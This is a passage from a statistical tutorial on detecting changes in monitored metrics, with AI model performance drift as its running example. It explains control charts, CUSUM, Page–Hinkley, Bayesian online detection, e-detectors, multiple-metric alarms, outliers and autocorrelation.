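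Binary segmentation did less well in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared 25 methods with the one already in use at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, on 174 series that Mozilla's engineers had annotated. Mozilla's method compares measurements before and after each software revision, and reports a change only if the t-statistic is very large (above 7) and the measurements differ by more than 2%. It had 99% precision but only 58% recall, for an F1 of 0.71. Binary segmentation scored 0.68 with default settings and 0.70 after tuning. ZERO scored only 0.41, probably because these series contained more changes.

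The best single method, which MongoDB uses, had an F1 of 0.73 with default settings and 0.74 after tuning. Besbes and colleagues raised F1 to 0.78, with 86% precision and 75% recall, by accepting a change only if at least three of four offline methods reported it within five observations of one another. They scored this combination on the same 174 series they had used to select and tune the four methods, so it may do somewhat worse on new data.

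The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do the operator. Mozilla's original method would suit a team that can investigate only a few reports, and the combination would suit one that would rather check some false alarms than miss a real decline. Operators can't make this choice by F1 score alone, because it weights precision and recall equally.

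## Raising an alarm as data arrive

A change-point search works on a complete record, but an operator monitoring a live system cannot wait for one. Running an ordinary significance test each day and acting on the first significant result causes far too many false alarms, even if each test is sound on its own.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The chance of a false alarm grows each time an analyst tests the data, so an analyst who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result from pure noise.

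Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on a language-model judge that regularly re-graded answers people had already graded. After each new grade, a z-test checked whether the recent gap between the judge's grades and the human ones had moved from its starting level. When nothing changed, the test still raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li changed the judge partway through, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second. A test like this can appear to detect real changes quickly just because it raises so many alarms.

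Calculating a new confidence interval for an AI assistant's metric at every check also inflates the false alarm rate, according to glide-py's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics library.

### Average run length and detection delay

Most monitoring rules will raise a false alarm sooner or later if they run for long enough. The useful question is how long that takes. If N is the number of observations up to the alarm, the *average run length* for an unchanged process is

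ARL<sub>0</sub> = E<sub>∞</sub>[N],

where the subscript ∞ means that the change never comes. A daily test with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm has an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 20 days. ARL<sub>1</sub> is the average number of observations before an alarm when the process has already changed at the start.

In practice, the change comes later, and the delay depends on what the rule has accumulated by then. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) therefore uses worst-case average delays. One is the largest value, over all possible change times ν, of E<sub>ν</sub>[N − ν | N > ν], the mean delay given that no false alarm came before the change. A stricter version also assumes the least favourable data before the change.

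An average run length can be misleading because many false alarms come sooner than the average. If a chart has the same small chance of a false alarm every day and averages 370 days between false alarms, half of the waits are shorter than 257 days. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 63%.

### Four control charts

Factories developed *control charts* to tell when a machine had gone out of adjustment. The formulas below use μ<sub>0</sub> for the baseline mean, σ for the standard deviation and x<sub>t</sub> for the score on day t. All the formulas except the Shewhart chart's are for detecting a decline.

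The **Shewhart chart** raises an alarm when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from the mean:

x<sub>t</sub> < μ<sub>0</sub> − 3σ or x<sub>t</sub> > μ<sub>0</sub> + 3σ.

It has no memory, so a month of slightly poor days counts for no more than one.

The **cumulative sum** (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the shortfalls:

C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + μ<sub>0</sub> − K − x<sub>t</sub>), with C<sub>0</sub> = 0.

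The chart raises an alarm when C<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold H. The *allowance* K is the shortfall that the chart tolerates each day. Without it, ordinary noise would often push the sum over the threshold. Taking the maximum with zero prevents good days from building up a credit that would hide a later decline.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift the analyst wants to detect. The reason is clear from the likelihood ratio of change to no change. For a normal score and a drop of size δ, this ratio is

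L<sub>t</sub> = exp[(δ/σ²) × (μ<sub>0</sub> − δ/2 − x<sub>t</sub>)].

With K = δ/2, the CUSUM therefore adds up the logarithm of the evidence for a change, apart from a constant factor. It restarts from zero whenever the recent data fit the old level better than the new one. According to Shin and colleagues, if the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

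The **Page–Hinkley test** compares each score with the running mean x̄<sub>t</sub> instead of a fixed baseline:

m<sub>t</sub> = m<sub>t−1</sub> + (x̄<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t</sub> − δ).

Here δ is the daily allowance. The test raises an alarm when m<sub>t</sub> has risen more than λ above its lowest value so far. It does not need a separate baseline, but a decline gradually lowers the mean it uses for comparison.

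The **exponentially weighted moving average** (EWMA) gives recent observations more weight than old ones:

z<sub>t</sub> = w x<sub>t</sub> + (1 − w) z<sub>t−1</sub>, with z<sub>0</sub> = μ<sub>0</sub>.

After the first few observations, the lower limit of an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart is approximately μ<sub>0</sub> − Lσ√(w/(2 − w)), where w is the weight on the newest observation and L is often 3. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* notes that a w of 1 turns the chart into a Shewhart chart, while a w near 0 makes it behave much like a CUSUM.

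The benefit of memory depends on the size of the change. This table gives average run lengths for two-sided charts applied to independent normal data. The CUSUM uses the common settings K = 0.5σ and H = 5σ.

| Chart | No change | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limits at 3σ | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as quickly as the Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker to detect a very large shift, and some operators run both.

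The CUSUM figures for no change and a 1σ shift come from SigmaXL and match those from JMP; both are statistical software packages. Starting the sum at H/2 instead of zero reduces the delay for a 1σ shift to 6.35 observations, while ARL<sub>0</sub> falls only to 430. This suits an operator who has just installed an update and wants to watch it closely. However, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, such calculations assume that the shift is present from the start and that the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation.

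### The charts on the constructed series

With the baseline mean of 56.75% and standard deviation of 3.69 points, the lower Shewhart limit is 45.7%. The worst day scores 48%, so the chart never raises an alarm. With a fall of this size and normal noise, the chart would take 23 days on average to raise one.

The CUSUM has an allowance of 2.375 points, half of the true fall, and a threshold of 14.8 points, or four standard deviations. Each day, it adds 54.375 minus that day's score to its running sum. The EWMA has a weight of 0.25 and a lower limit of 52.56. The Page–Hinkley test uses the same allowance and threshold as the CUSUM. All three start on day 1.

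| Day | Percentage passed | CUSUM | EWMA | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 0 | 56.45 | 0 |
| 9 | 54 | 0.4 | 55.84 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 4.8 | 54.38 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 52 | 7.1 | 53.79 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 56 | 5.5 | 54.34 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 48 | 11.9 | 52.75 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 52 | 14.3 | 52.57 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 50 | **18.6** | **51.92** | 8.6 |
| 16 | 54 | 19.0 | 52.44 | 6.6 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA both raise an alarm on day 15, the seventh day after the change. The EWMA came within 0.01 points of its limit on day 14. The CUSUM also estimates when the change happened, from the last day its sum was at zero. This was day 8, the correct date, which the search over past splits missed.

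The CUSUM has an advantage here because its allowance matches the true fall, which a real operator would not know beforehand. But the common settings, an allowance of 0.5σ and a threshold of 5σ, also give an alarm on day 15. With the matched settings, a standard approximation gives an average of about 900 days between false alarms and about 7 days to detect this fall. Both figures rely on the average of eight baseline days being the exact long-run mean, and an error in that average could change them greatly.

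Page–Hinkley misses this decline because its history is so short. By day 15, the new scores have pulled the running mean down from 56.75% to 54.4%, so a score of 50% looks much less unusual than it would against the original baseline. A lower threshold would catch the decline but would also raise more false alarms.

### A running probability of change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, set out how Bayesian online detection works. They call the time since the last change the *run length*, which is not the same as the average run length of a chart. For each new observation, the method takes these steps:

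1. For each possible run length r, predict the new observation from the last r observations alone.
2. Multiply the probability of r by the probability that this prediction gave to the observed value.
3. Pass a share H(r) of the result to "a change has just occurred" and the rest to run length r + 1.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

H is the *hazard*, the chance of a change at each step. If changes come every 250 days on average and are equally likely on any day, H is 1/250.

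In a simplified version for the constructed series, the analyst knows both levels and the noise, and only one change is possible. With a hazard of 1/100, the probability that the fall has happened is 2% on day 8, 72% on day 13 and 96% on day 15. With a hazard of 1/1,000, it is 72% on day 15. An analyst who acts at 95% would therefore raise an alarm with the first hazard but not with the second. The analyst cannot tell from 16 days of data which hazard is right.

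These probabilities are correct only if the model is. Adams and MacKay assume that observations within a segment are independent and come from a known type of distribution, and that the levels of different segments are unrelated. The method does not guarantee any particular false alarm rate, so an operator who needs a specific rate has to check it by simulation.

The computation for each new observation grows with the length of the record. Adams and MacKay keep it manageable by dropping very unlikely run lengths. They illustrate the method with well-drilling measurements, share prices and the dates of coal-mining disasters, but these examples do not measure its error rates.

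### Evidence that stays valid at every look

*Anytime-valid* methods keep their guarantee no matter how often the analyst checks the data or when the analyst stops. Most use *e-values*, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 when nothing has changed.

One can think of an e-value as the result of a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets each day that the system has got worse, at odds that are fair if it has not. The gambler's wealth W<sub>n</sub> after n days is the product of the daily results. *Ville's inequality* limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

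P(W<sub>n</sub> ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

If the analyst raises an alarm only when wealth reaches 20, the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if they check after every observation.

The likelihood ratio L<sub>t</sub> is one such bet, but it needs a model of the data. Li uses a bet that requires only a bounded score and a known baseline average. To detect a fall below the baseline average q<sub>0</sub>, the daily result is

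e<sub>t</sub> = 1 + b<sub>t</sub>(q<sub>0</sub> − g<sub>t</sub>),

where g<sub>t</sub> is the new score and b<sub>t</sub> is the size of the bet. The analyst chooses b<sub>t</sub> before seeing the score and keeps it small enough that the result cannot be negative. The scores don't have to be normal or have a constant spread, but their expected value, given everything seen so far, must stay at q<sub>0</sub> while nothing has changed. A metric with a daily cycle can break this condition.

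In the constructed system, whether there is an alarm depends on when the betting starts. If the operator knows about an update on day 9 and starts betting then, using the likelihood ratio, wealth reaches $62 on day 13, above the threshold of $20. If the betting starts on day 1, the good days reduce wealth to about a tenth of a cent by day 8. The later decline only brings it back to $1 by day 16, so there is no alarm.

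An *e-detector* solves this by starting a new bet every day. In one version from Shin and colleagues, the gambler adds a fresh dollar each day, so total wealth is

M<sub>t</sub> = L<sub>t</sub>(M<sub>t−1</sub> + 1), with M<sub>0</sub> = 0.

Raising an alarm when M<sub>t</sub> ≥ 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. If the bets are fair, the gambler's expected wealth at the alarm cannot exceed the expected number of dollars put in, which is the average run length. Wealth at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the average run length is too.

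For a guarantee of 370 days, the method raises an alarm on the constructed series on day 14, when M<sub>t</sub> reaches 553. The CUSUM version keeps only the most successful bet instead of adding them all up, so it can never be quicker at an equal threshold, and here it reaches the threshold on day 15. Its guarantee is also very cautious. The earlier CUSUM threshold of 14.8 points corresponds to wealth of 171, which guarantees only 171 days between false alarms, but the actual average is about 900.

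Shin and colleagues illustrated the method with the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They looked for a rise in the average points difference from −1 or lower to above +1, assuming only that no game was decided by more than 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

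An operator may want a stronger guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance of any false alarm over the system's whole life. The gambler must then divide a single dollar among all future starting dates, so later bets get smaller stakes and take longer to reach the threshold. Shin and colleagues say the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the bet starting on day j gets a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)), a fall like the one in the constructed series takes about 9 days to detect if it begins after day 8, and about 18 days if it begins after a year. With the weaker guarantee of 370 days between false alarms, it takes about 7 days in either case. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes this longer delay.

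A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to estimation. It is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true mean. The operator can raise an alarm as soon as the whole interval lies below an acceptable level. These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals. For normal data, a standard version is at least one and a half times as wide, so the same precision takes more than twice as much data.

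Confidence sequences can also be used to detect change when the baseline is unknown. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a method by Shekhar and Ramdas that builds one sequence forwards from the start of the record and another backwards from the latest observation. The method signals a change if no single mean fits both.

Li compared e-values with a Page–Hinkley test on real changes to the judge. Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold using 60 separate streams without a change, aiming for a false alarm rate of 10%. Both methods stayed below that rate. When a newer version of the judge graded slightly more leniently, the e-values detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley.

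This is strong evidence for e-values in Li's setting, but that setting suits them because a fixed set of human-graded answers provides an exact baseline. They were also slow, with a median delay of 498 items for the lenient judge on the first dataset, though the method used only every fifth item.

A threshold calibrated on one system may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set CUSUM thresholds on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The charts detected 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. An e-value threshold does not need this calibration, but it still needs a correct baseline for each model.

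Anytime-valid methods can also adapt to the kind of change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a method that learns from past observations how the data may have shifted and bets on that shift. This helps when an operator monitors text and cannot specify in advance what a change would look like.

### Monitoring many metrics

An operator who checks 100 metrics daily on separate Shewhart charts, each averaging one false alarm every 370 days, can expect a false alarm about every four days (370/100 = 3.7). If the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 85%. When metrics tend to move together, false alarms cluster, but their average number stays the same.

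*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common methods for comparing new data with a reference sample. It found that small false alarm rates can add up to frequent alerts, which people may learn to ignore. The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of metrics. In the paper's tests, the correction reduced false alarms but often made the methods less sensitive to real changes.

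The correction reduces sensitivity much more for Shewhart charts than for CUSUMs. To keep 100 Shewhart charts to a combined rate of one false alarm every 370 days, the operator has to move the limits from 3 to 4.2 standard deviations. This raises the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 44 days to about 1,450. For a CUSUM with K = 0.5σ, making false alarms 100 times rarer means raising the threshold from 5 to about 9.6 standard deviations, which raises the delay for the same shift from 10 days to about 20. The CUSUM's delay rises less because it accumulates evidence from day to day, so a lasting shift soon reaches even the higher threshold.

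An operator may want to limit the proportion of alarms that are false, rather than limit all false alarms. The expected value of this proportion is the *false discovery rate*. An operator who investigates ten alarms a month may accept two false ones. A common procedure ranks the metrics by strength of evidence and lowers the threshold when many of them show a change. With 100 metrics, an alarm on one metric alone requires an e-value 100 times the ordinary threshold, but if ten metrics show a change at once, each e-value needs to be only ten times that threshold.

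The false discovery rate is hard to control when monitoring never ends. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that if the analyst stops at the first alarm and nothing has changed by then, every reported change is false. A procedure that is certain to raise a false alarm eventually therefore cannot keep the rate low at every possible stopping time.

According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), methods that do control it raise their thresholds over time, so they can be very slow to detect a late change. The review describes an alternative called *error over patience*, which measures errors relative to how long the analyst has been monitoring and so allows more false alarms over a longer period, much as an average run length does for a single metric.

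### A running system: AI Stupid Level

The website AI Stupid Level repeatedly tests commercial language models for signs of decline. According to its *How we test AI models and detect drift*, it runs coding tests every four hours, and reasoning and tool-use tests once a day. Each model has a separate Page–Hinkley detector for each of these three groups of tests, and each detector uses one result a day. A detector needs ten days of results before it can raise an alarm, and it restarts whenever the tests change.

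On a scale of 0 to 100, the daily allowance is 1 point. The threshold is 30 points for coding and reasoning. For tool use, it is 50 points, and the statistic has to stay above it for three consecutive days.

On the constructed series, the coding detector would peak at 21.5 points on day 15 and raise no alarm. If the system then scored 52% every day, the alarm would come on day 30. A longer history makes the running mean more stable, so with 50 days at the old level and no noise, the detector would flag the same fall in ten days. According to AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5*, the detectors for that model had 50 to 52 days of history in mid-November 2026.

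The site simulated lasting drops to see how many the coding and reasoning rule would detect within 30 days. The median delay is in brackets:

| Daily standard deviation | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91% (18 days) | 100% (8 days) | none in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88% (15 days) | 100% (7 days) | one in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84% (11 days) | 98% (5 days) | one in about 180 days |

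The delays get shorter as the noise increases because noise helps push the statistic over the threshold, whether or not there is a decline. At the highest noise level, the chance of a false alarm in any 30 days is about 15%, so some of the detections are probably luck.

Tool-use scores have a typical daily standard deviation of 3.9 points. According to the site's calculations, the ordinary rule would give about two false alarms a month across all the models, while the stricter rule would give one every three to four months. But the stricter rule catches fewer than half of 3-point declines within 30 days and takes a median of 15 days to detect a 5-point decline.

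Results from real monitoring are harder to interpret. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) reports seven alerts without supporting evidence in 1,332 model-days, or about one every 190 model-days. This is not a false alarm rate, because some of the alerts may have been real changes that nobody announced. The site found no decline linked to a known version change in that period, so the data cannot show how many real declines the detector misses.

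To detect sudden failures, the site AI Stupid Level runs two short test tasks every hour. It compares scores from the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with those from the previous seven days using *Welch's t-test*, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. It raises an alarm only if the mean score falls by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. In a replay of past data described in the site's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, the test detected all 22 artificial drops from 100 to 50 points, with a median delay of four hours.

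The site repeats this ordinary test every hour, so the 1% level does not describe its false alarm rate. With 25 models and two comparisons an hour, the site runs 1,200 tests a day, and a 1% false positive rate would produce about 12 false alarms a day. The 12-point minimum has to prevent most of them. Until September 2026, the hourly check raised an alarm for any 10% fall in the 24-hour average, without a significance test, and it also cut answers off at 500 tokens. The site has since retracted all 446 incidents this version reported.

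## Outliers and dependent observations

Most of the calculations so far assume that daily scores scatter fairly evenly around a level, and that one day's score doesn't help predict the next. Monitored metrics often violate both assumptions. An outage can produce a score far outside the usual range, and scores can stay low for days without any lasting change in behaviour.

### What one extreme day does

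Suppose a tool server fails on day 12 of the constructed series, and the system passes 20% of its tasks that day instead of 56%. With a penalty of 219, the penalised search found no change in the original series, but it now finds changes after days 11 and 12. With all 16 days in one segment, the squared distances total 1,332, most of it from day 12 because squaring magnifies large distances. Putting day 12 in its own segment lowers the total to 173, and adding the two penalties raises it to only 611. The search still misses the real step after day 8.

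An outage in the baseline does the opposite and hides the step. If the same failure happens on day 4 instead, the two phase means are almost equal:

| | Original series | 20% on day 12 | 20% on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard deviation | 3.7 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Lower Shewhart limit | 45.7% | 45.7% | 11.6% |
| Fall in the mean | 4.75 | 9.25 | 0.25 |
| Fall in the median | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| NAP | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

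Statisticians call this *masking*. With the outage in its baseline, the Shewhart chart would not raise an alarm even if the system scored 20% again. A CUSUM with common settings stays at zero from day 9 to day 16, because the inflated standard deviation makes its daily allowance larger than any of those days' shortfalls.

The outage on day 12 nearly doubles the fall in the mean, but it increases the spread by an even larger factor, so the test statistic for a known date drops from 2.97 to 2.20.

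### Noise or the event of interest

Whether a method should ignore an outlier depends on what produced it. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, use measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole to detect when it enters a new layer of rock. The probe sometimes malfunctions and records very low values, which are only a nuisance. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2018), in *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies*, look for planets around other stars in measurements of the stars' brightness, where a brief anomalous stretch is what they want to find.

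A score of 20% is not evidence of how the system performs if the test software crashed and recorded unfinished tasks as failures. But if the system really failed 40 of 50 tasks, the score may be the most important observation of the month, even though it is poor evidence of a lasting decline. An operator can investigate it as an incident and still keep it from distorting the baseline.

Deleting days just because they look odd is riskier. Day 6 of the constructed series, at 50%, is the worst baseline day, but nothing went wrong that day. Removing it increases the fall from 4.75 to 5.7 points and the test statistic from 2.97 to 4.2. A safer rule is to exclude a day only for a reason recorded outside the metric, such as a server error, and to apply the same rule to both phases.

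### Methods that resist outliers

Medians and ranks limit the influence of any one day. The median still falls by 5 points when the outage is on day 4, and NAP drops only to 0.74. But when the data are normal, a median needs about 57% more observations to be as precise as a mean, while a rank test needs only about 5% more than a test of means.

For a change-point search, the analyst can replace the squared distance with a *loss function* that grows more slowly. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that slower growth is not enough. Under any loss that keeps growing without limit, including the absolute distance, a sufficiently extreme outlier still gets its own segment. They recommend the *biweight loss*, which is the squared distance up to a cap:

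loss = min[(y − θ)², K²],

where y is the observation, θ is the level of the segment and K is the distance beyond which an observation counts as an outlier.

With K at three times the estimated noise of 6.3 points, the cap is 356, so keeping the day 12 outage in the surrounding segment adds at most that much to the cost. Giving it a segment of its own would add two penalties, totalling 438. The search therefore reports no change, as it did for the original series.

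The cap also delays the detection of real changes. Fearnhead and Rigaill show that every segment must contain more than β/K² observations, where β is the penalty for a change. For the borehole data, they set K to twice the standard deviation of the noise and β to 70 times its variance, so a segment needs at least 18 observations. Run as the data arrived, the method detected all but one of the changes after 21 to 27 observations, and the remaining, less pronounced one after 40. For a metric with one value a day, this would mean a delay of three weeks or more, and the eight days after the constructed step would be too few to count as a new level. Raising K shortens the delay but gives outliers more influence.

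In their simulations with heavy-tailed noise, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, the biweight loss usually gave the most accurate estimates of the level. It did badly with nearly normal noise when the true segments were only slightly longer than the minimum. The loss can also fail if several outliers in a row have similar values, because they look like a new level. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) uses the same capped loss in a method for live data.

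Another approach is to model brief anomalies rather than just resist them. CAPA (Collective And Point Anomalies), a method by Fisch and colleagues, distinguishes single odd observations from anomalous stretches. An operator could send the single observations to whoever handles incidents and the stretches to whoever investigates declines. CAPA treats a single anomaly as a momentary increase in variance, with its own penalty. Without this, according to *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (2020), a search for stretches of some minimum length would extend a single bad observation to that length.

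The software paper *anomaly* (2020) explains that CAPA assumes the metric has a typical state and returns to it after each anomalous stretch. This assumption suits an outage or a faulty update that the provider soon reverses, but is less suitable when the model is permanently replaced, because the old level is then no longer typical.

### When one day depends on the last

The simplest model of autocorrelation is the *first-order autoregressive model*. If e<sub>t</sub> is the distance of day t's score from its expected level, then

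e<sub>t</sub> = φe<sub>t−1</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>,

where φ is the correlation between neighbouring days and u<sub>t</sub> is fresh noise. With φ = 0.5, a day that is 8 points below the level is followed, on average, by days that are 4, 2 and 1 points below it. Poor days therefore come in runs, which can look like a change of level.

Such days partly repeat one another's information. For a long series, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent days by a factor of

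(1 + φ)/(1 − φ),

which is 3 when φ is 0.5. The mean of 90 such days is only as precise as the mean of 30 independent ones. The factor is a little lower for short series, so eight days are worth about 3.2.

This greatly increases false alarms. Suppose an analyst compares the eight days before a known date with the eight days after it, knows the spread of the daily scores, and uses a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. With φ = 0.5, the actual rate is about 19%, and for long phases it is about 26%. In the simulations in *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, the error rates of ordinary t-tests stayed the same or got worse as the series grew, while those of tests designed for correlated data approached the intended 5%.

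Searches for a change at an unknown date also need a higher threshold when the data are positively autocorrelated. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that it should be about √3, or 1.7, times as high when φ is 0.5. At that φ, the common method of estimating noise from day-to-day differences gives only 71% of the true value, because neighbouring days are alike. Using this estimate without raising the threshold leaves it at about 41% of what it should be.

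*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) measures the effect on PELT and on *wild binary segmentation* (WBS), which applies the single-change test to many randomly chosen stretches of the series. The researchers simulated series of 500 observations with no change and counted the changes each method reported, before and after correcting the data for autocorrelation. These are the averages over 1,000 series:

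| Correlation φ | WBS | WBS, corrected | PELT | PELT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 30.8 | 0.4 | 12.7 | 0.01 |

An analyst who ran WBS on uncorrected scores with φ = 0.5 could expect 16 false detections in a system that never changed. PELT does much better, but it also fails when the correlation is strong.

Live alarms have the same weakness. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that autocorrelation could make an unadjusted method raise an alarm every time, whether or not there was a change. Estimating the long-run variance, which includes the effect of the correlation, helped when the change was not small and the correlation was not strong. E-values also lose their guarantee, because after a run of poor days the expected score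 is below the baseline average even though nothing has changed.

### Ranks give no protection

Converting scores to ranks removes extreme values but not dependence, because neighbouring days still have similar ranks. For normal data with φ = 0.5 and long phases, a rank test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 25%, almost as high as that of a test of means. Counting orderings also fails, because dependence makes orderings that keep similar days together more likely than others.

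Evidence from other fields mostly agrees. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* finds that a rank test gives too many false positives on correlated results from repeated training and testing. *A comparative study of statistical methods for identifying differentially expressed genes* reports better results for the rank-sum test. In its simulations of neighbouring tissue samples, the test stayed close to its intended error rate under weak and moderate correlation and failed only under strong correlation, while a z-test failed even under moderate correlation.

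Simulation studies of the nonoverlap measures have mainly reported averages. In *Comparing "visual" effect size indices for single-case designs*, Manolov, Solanas and Leiva simulated 100,000 series for each combination of conditions. When there was no effect, autocorrelation raised the average PND and PAND but left PEM almost unchanged. It lowered PEM when there was an effect. In *Choosing among techniques for quantifying single-case intervention effectiveness*, Manolov, Solanas and colleagues found that NAP's average barely moved for autocorrelation up to 0.6, while IRD was clearly distorted from about 0.5.

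Autocorrelation leaves NAP's average stable but spreads its values more widely around 0.5, so extreme values become more common in both directions and an alarm based on NAP goes off falsely more often. When nothing has changed, a NAP at least as far from 0.5 as the constructed series' 0.86 occurs about 2% of the time if the days are independent, but roughly 10% of the time if φ is 0.5.

Correlations of this size are common in single-case research. Barnard-Brak, Watkins and Richman, in *Autocorrelation and estimates of treatment effect size for single-case experimental design data*, found that autocorrelation averaged 0.46 across 304 series. NAP, IRD and PND tended to be related to the degree of autocorrelation, while Tau-U, the standardised mean difference and the log response ratio were not. A real step makes days within each phase resemble one another, so a large effect can raise both NAP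 and the measured autocorrelation. The relationship is therefore not enough reason to drop NAP, IRD and PND for autocorrelated data, though Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, recommends this in its page on the study. An earlier simulation, *Comparing N = 1 effect size indices in presence of autocorrelation* (Manolov and Solanas Pérez, 2008), found PND less affected than most of the measures it compared.

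### Cycles and repeated users

Weekly cycles are a predictable form of dependence. Suppose a system passes 58% of users' tasks on weekdays and 50% at weekends, when people bring different work. If the provider installs an update on a Saturday, an analyst who compares the previous five weekdays with the next four days will find a fall from 58% to 54%, even if the update did nothing. Comparing the full week before the update with the full week after it gives 55.7% for both.

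The simplest remedy is therefore to average over complete cycles, though a weekly average reduces 56 daily values to eight and can delay an alarm by several days. With a longer history, the analyst can instead subtract the usual level for each weekday. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), a guide for ozone researchers, recommends removing seasonal patterns and allowing for autocorrelation before looking for changes. If a change has no known cause, it suggests checking nearby measuring stations. An AI operator could similarly check whether the results of another model tested with the same software changed on the same day.

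Dependence also arises within a single day, when several requests come from the same user or conversation. If each user sends k requests and the correlation between results for the same user is ρ, the variance of the pass rate grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For 100 users who each send 10 requests, with ρ = 0.2, this factor is 2.8. The 1,000 requests then give as precise an estimate as about 357 independent ones, and the standard error of a 57% pass rate is 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.6.

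An analyst can deal with this by comparing one score per user, or by keeping each user's requests together when estimating the uncertainty. In the tissue simulations, a method of the second kind kept its error rate satisfactory even under strong correlation. Neither approach helps much if a few customers send most of the traffic, because the data then come from few independent sources.

### Correcting for dependence

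A *block permutation* test shuffles stretches of consecutive days instead of single days, which preserves the dependence within each stretch. In the constructed series, two-day blocks can be divided between the phases in 70 ways. The actual division gives the largest fall, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. Four-day blocks preserve more of the dependence but allow only six divisions. The actual division again gives the largest fall, but the p-value is now 1/6, or 17%, so no result from these 16 days could be significant with blocks that long.

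Longer series make such tests practical. *The Permutation Distancing Test for dependent single-case observational AB-phase design data* describes a permutation test designed for dependent observations. With 30 observations, its false alarm rate was 5–7% under autocorrelation, and it detected medium-sized effects more than 80% of the time when autocorrelation was 0.45 or lower. With 60 observations, it detected them that often at every level of autocorrelation tested.

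The analyst can also estimate φ and remove the predictable part of each score by subtracting φ times the previous day's score. The corrected methods avoided most false changes this way, but the subtraction also weakens real ones. With φ = 0.5, a step of 4.75 points shows in full on the first day but shrinks to about 2.4 points from the second day on. In series with three real changes and a correlation of 0.75, corrected PELT found only 1.6 changes on average.

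The large first-day difference can also produce a false change point right next to the true one. *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2014) removes segments of length one for this reason. An operator who does the same needs a separate check for one-day outages.

Estimating φ is difficult because a step and autocorrelation look alike. In the constructed series, the correlation between neighbouring days is about zero if the analyst ignores the step, but −0.62 if the analyst first subtracts each phase's mean. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* reports estimates from −0.27 to 0.55 for one series of rainfall records, depending on the method. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) finds that using a value of φ that is much too low can increase false positives, but that a first-order model protects reasonably well even when the true dependence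 is more complicated.

More elaborate models estimate cycles, autocorrelation and shifts in level together, as *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) does. Such models can attribute a pattern to the wrong component. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) tested its method on simulated data with a slow cycle and no abrupt changes. In about half the simulations, the method modelled the cycle as first-order autocorrelation, which led to more false positives.

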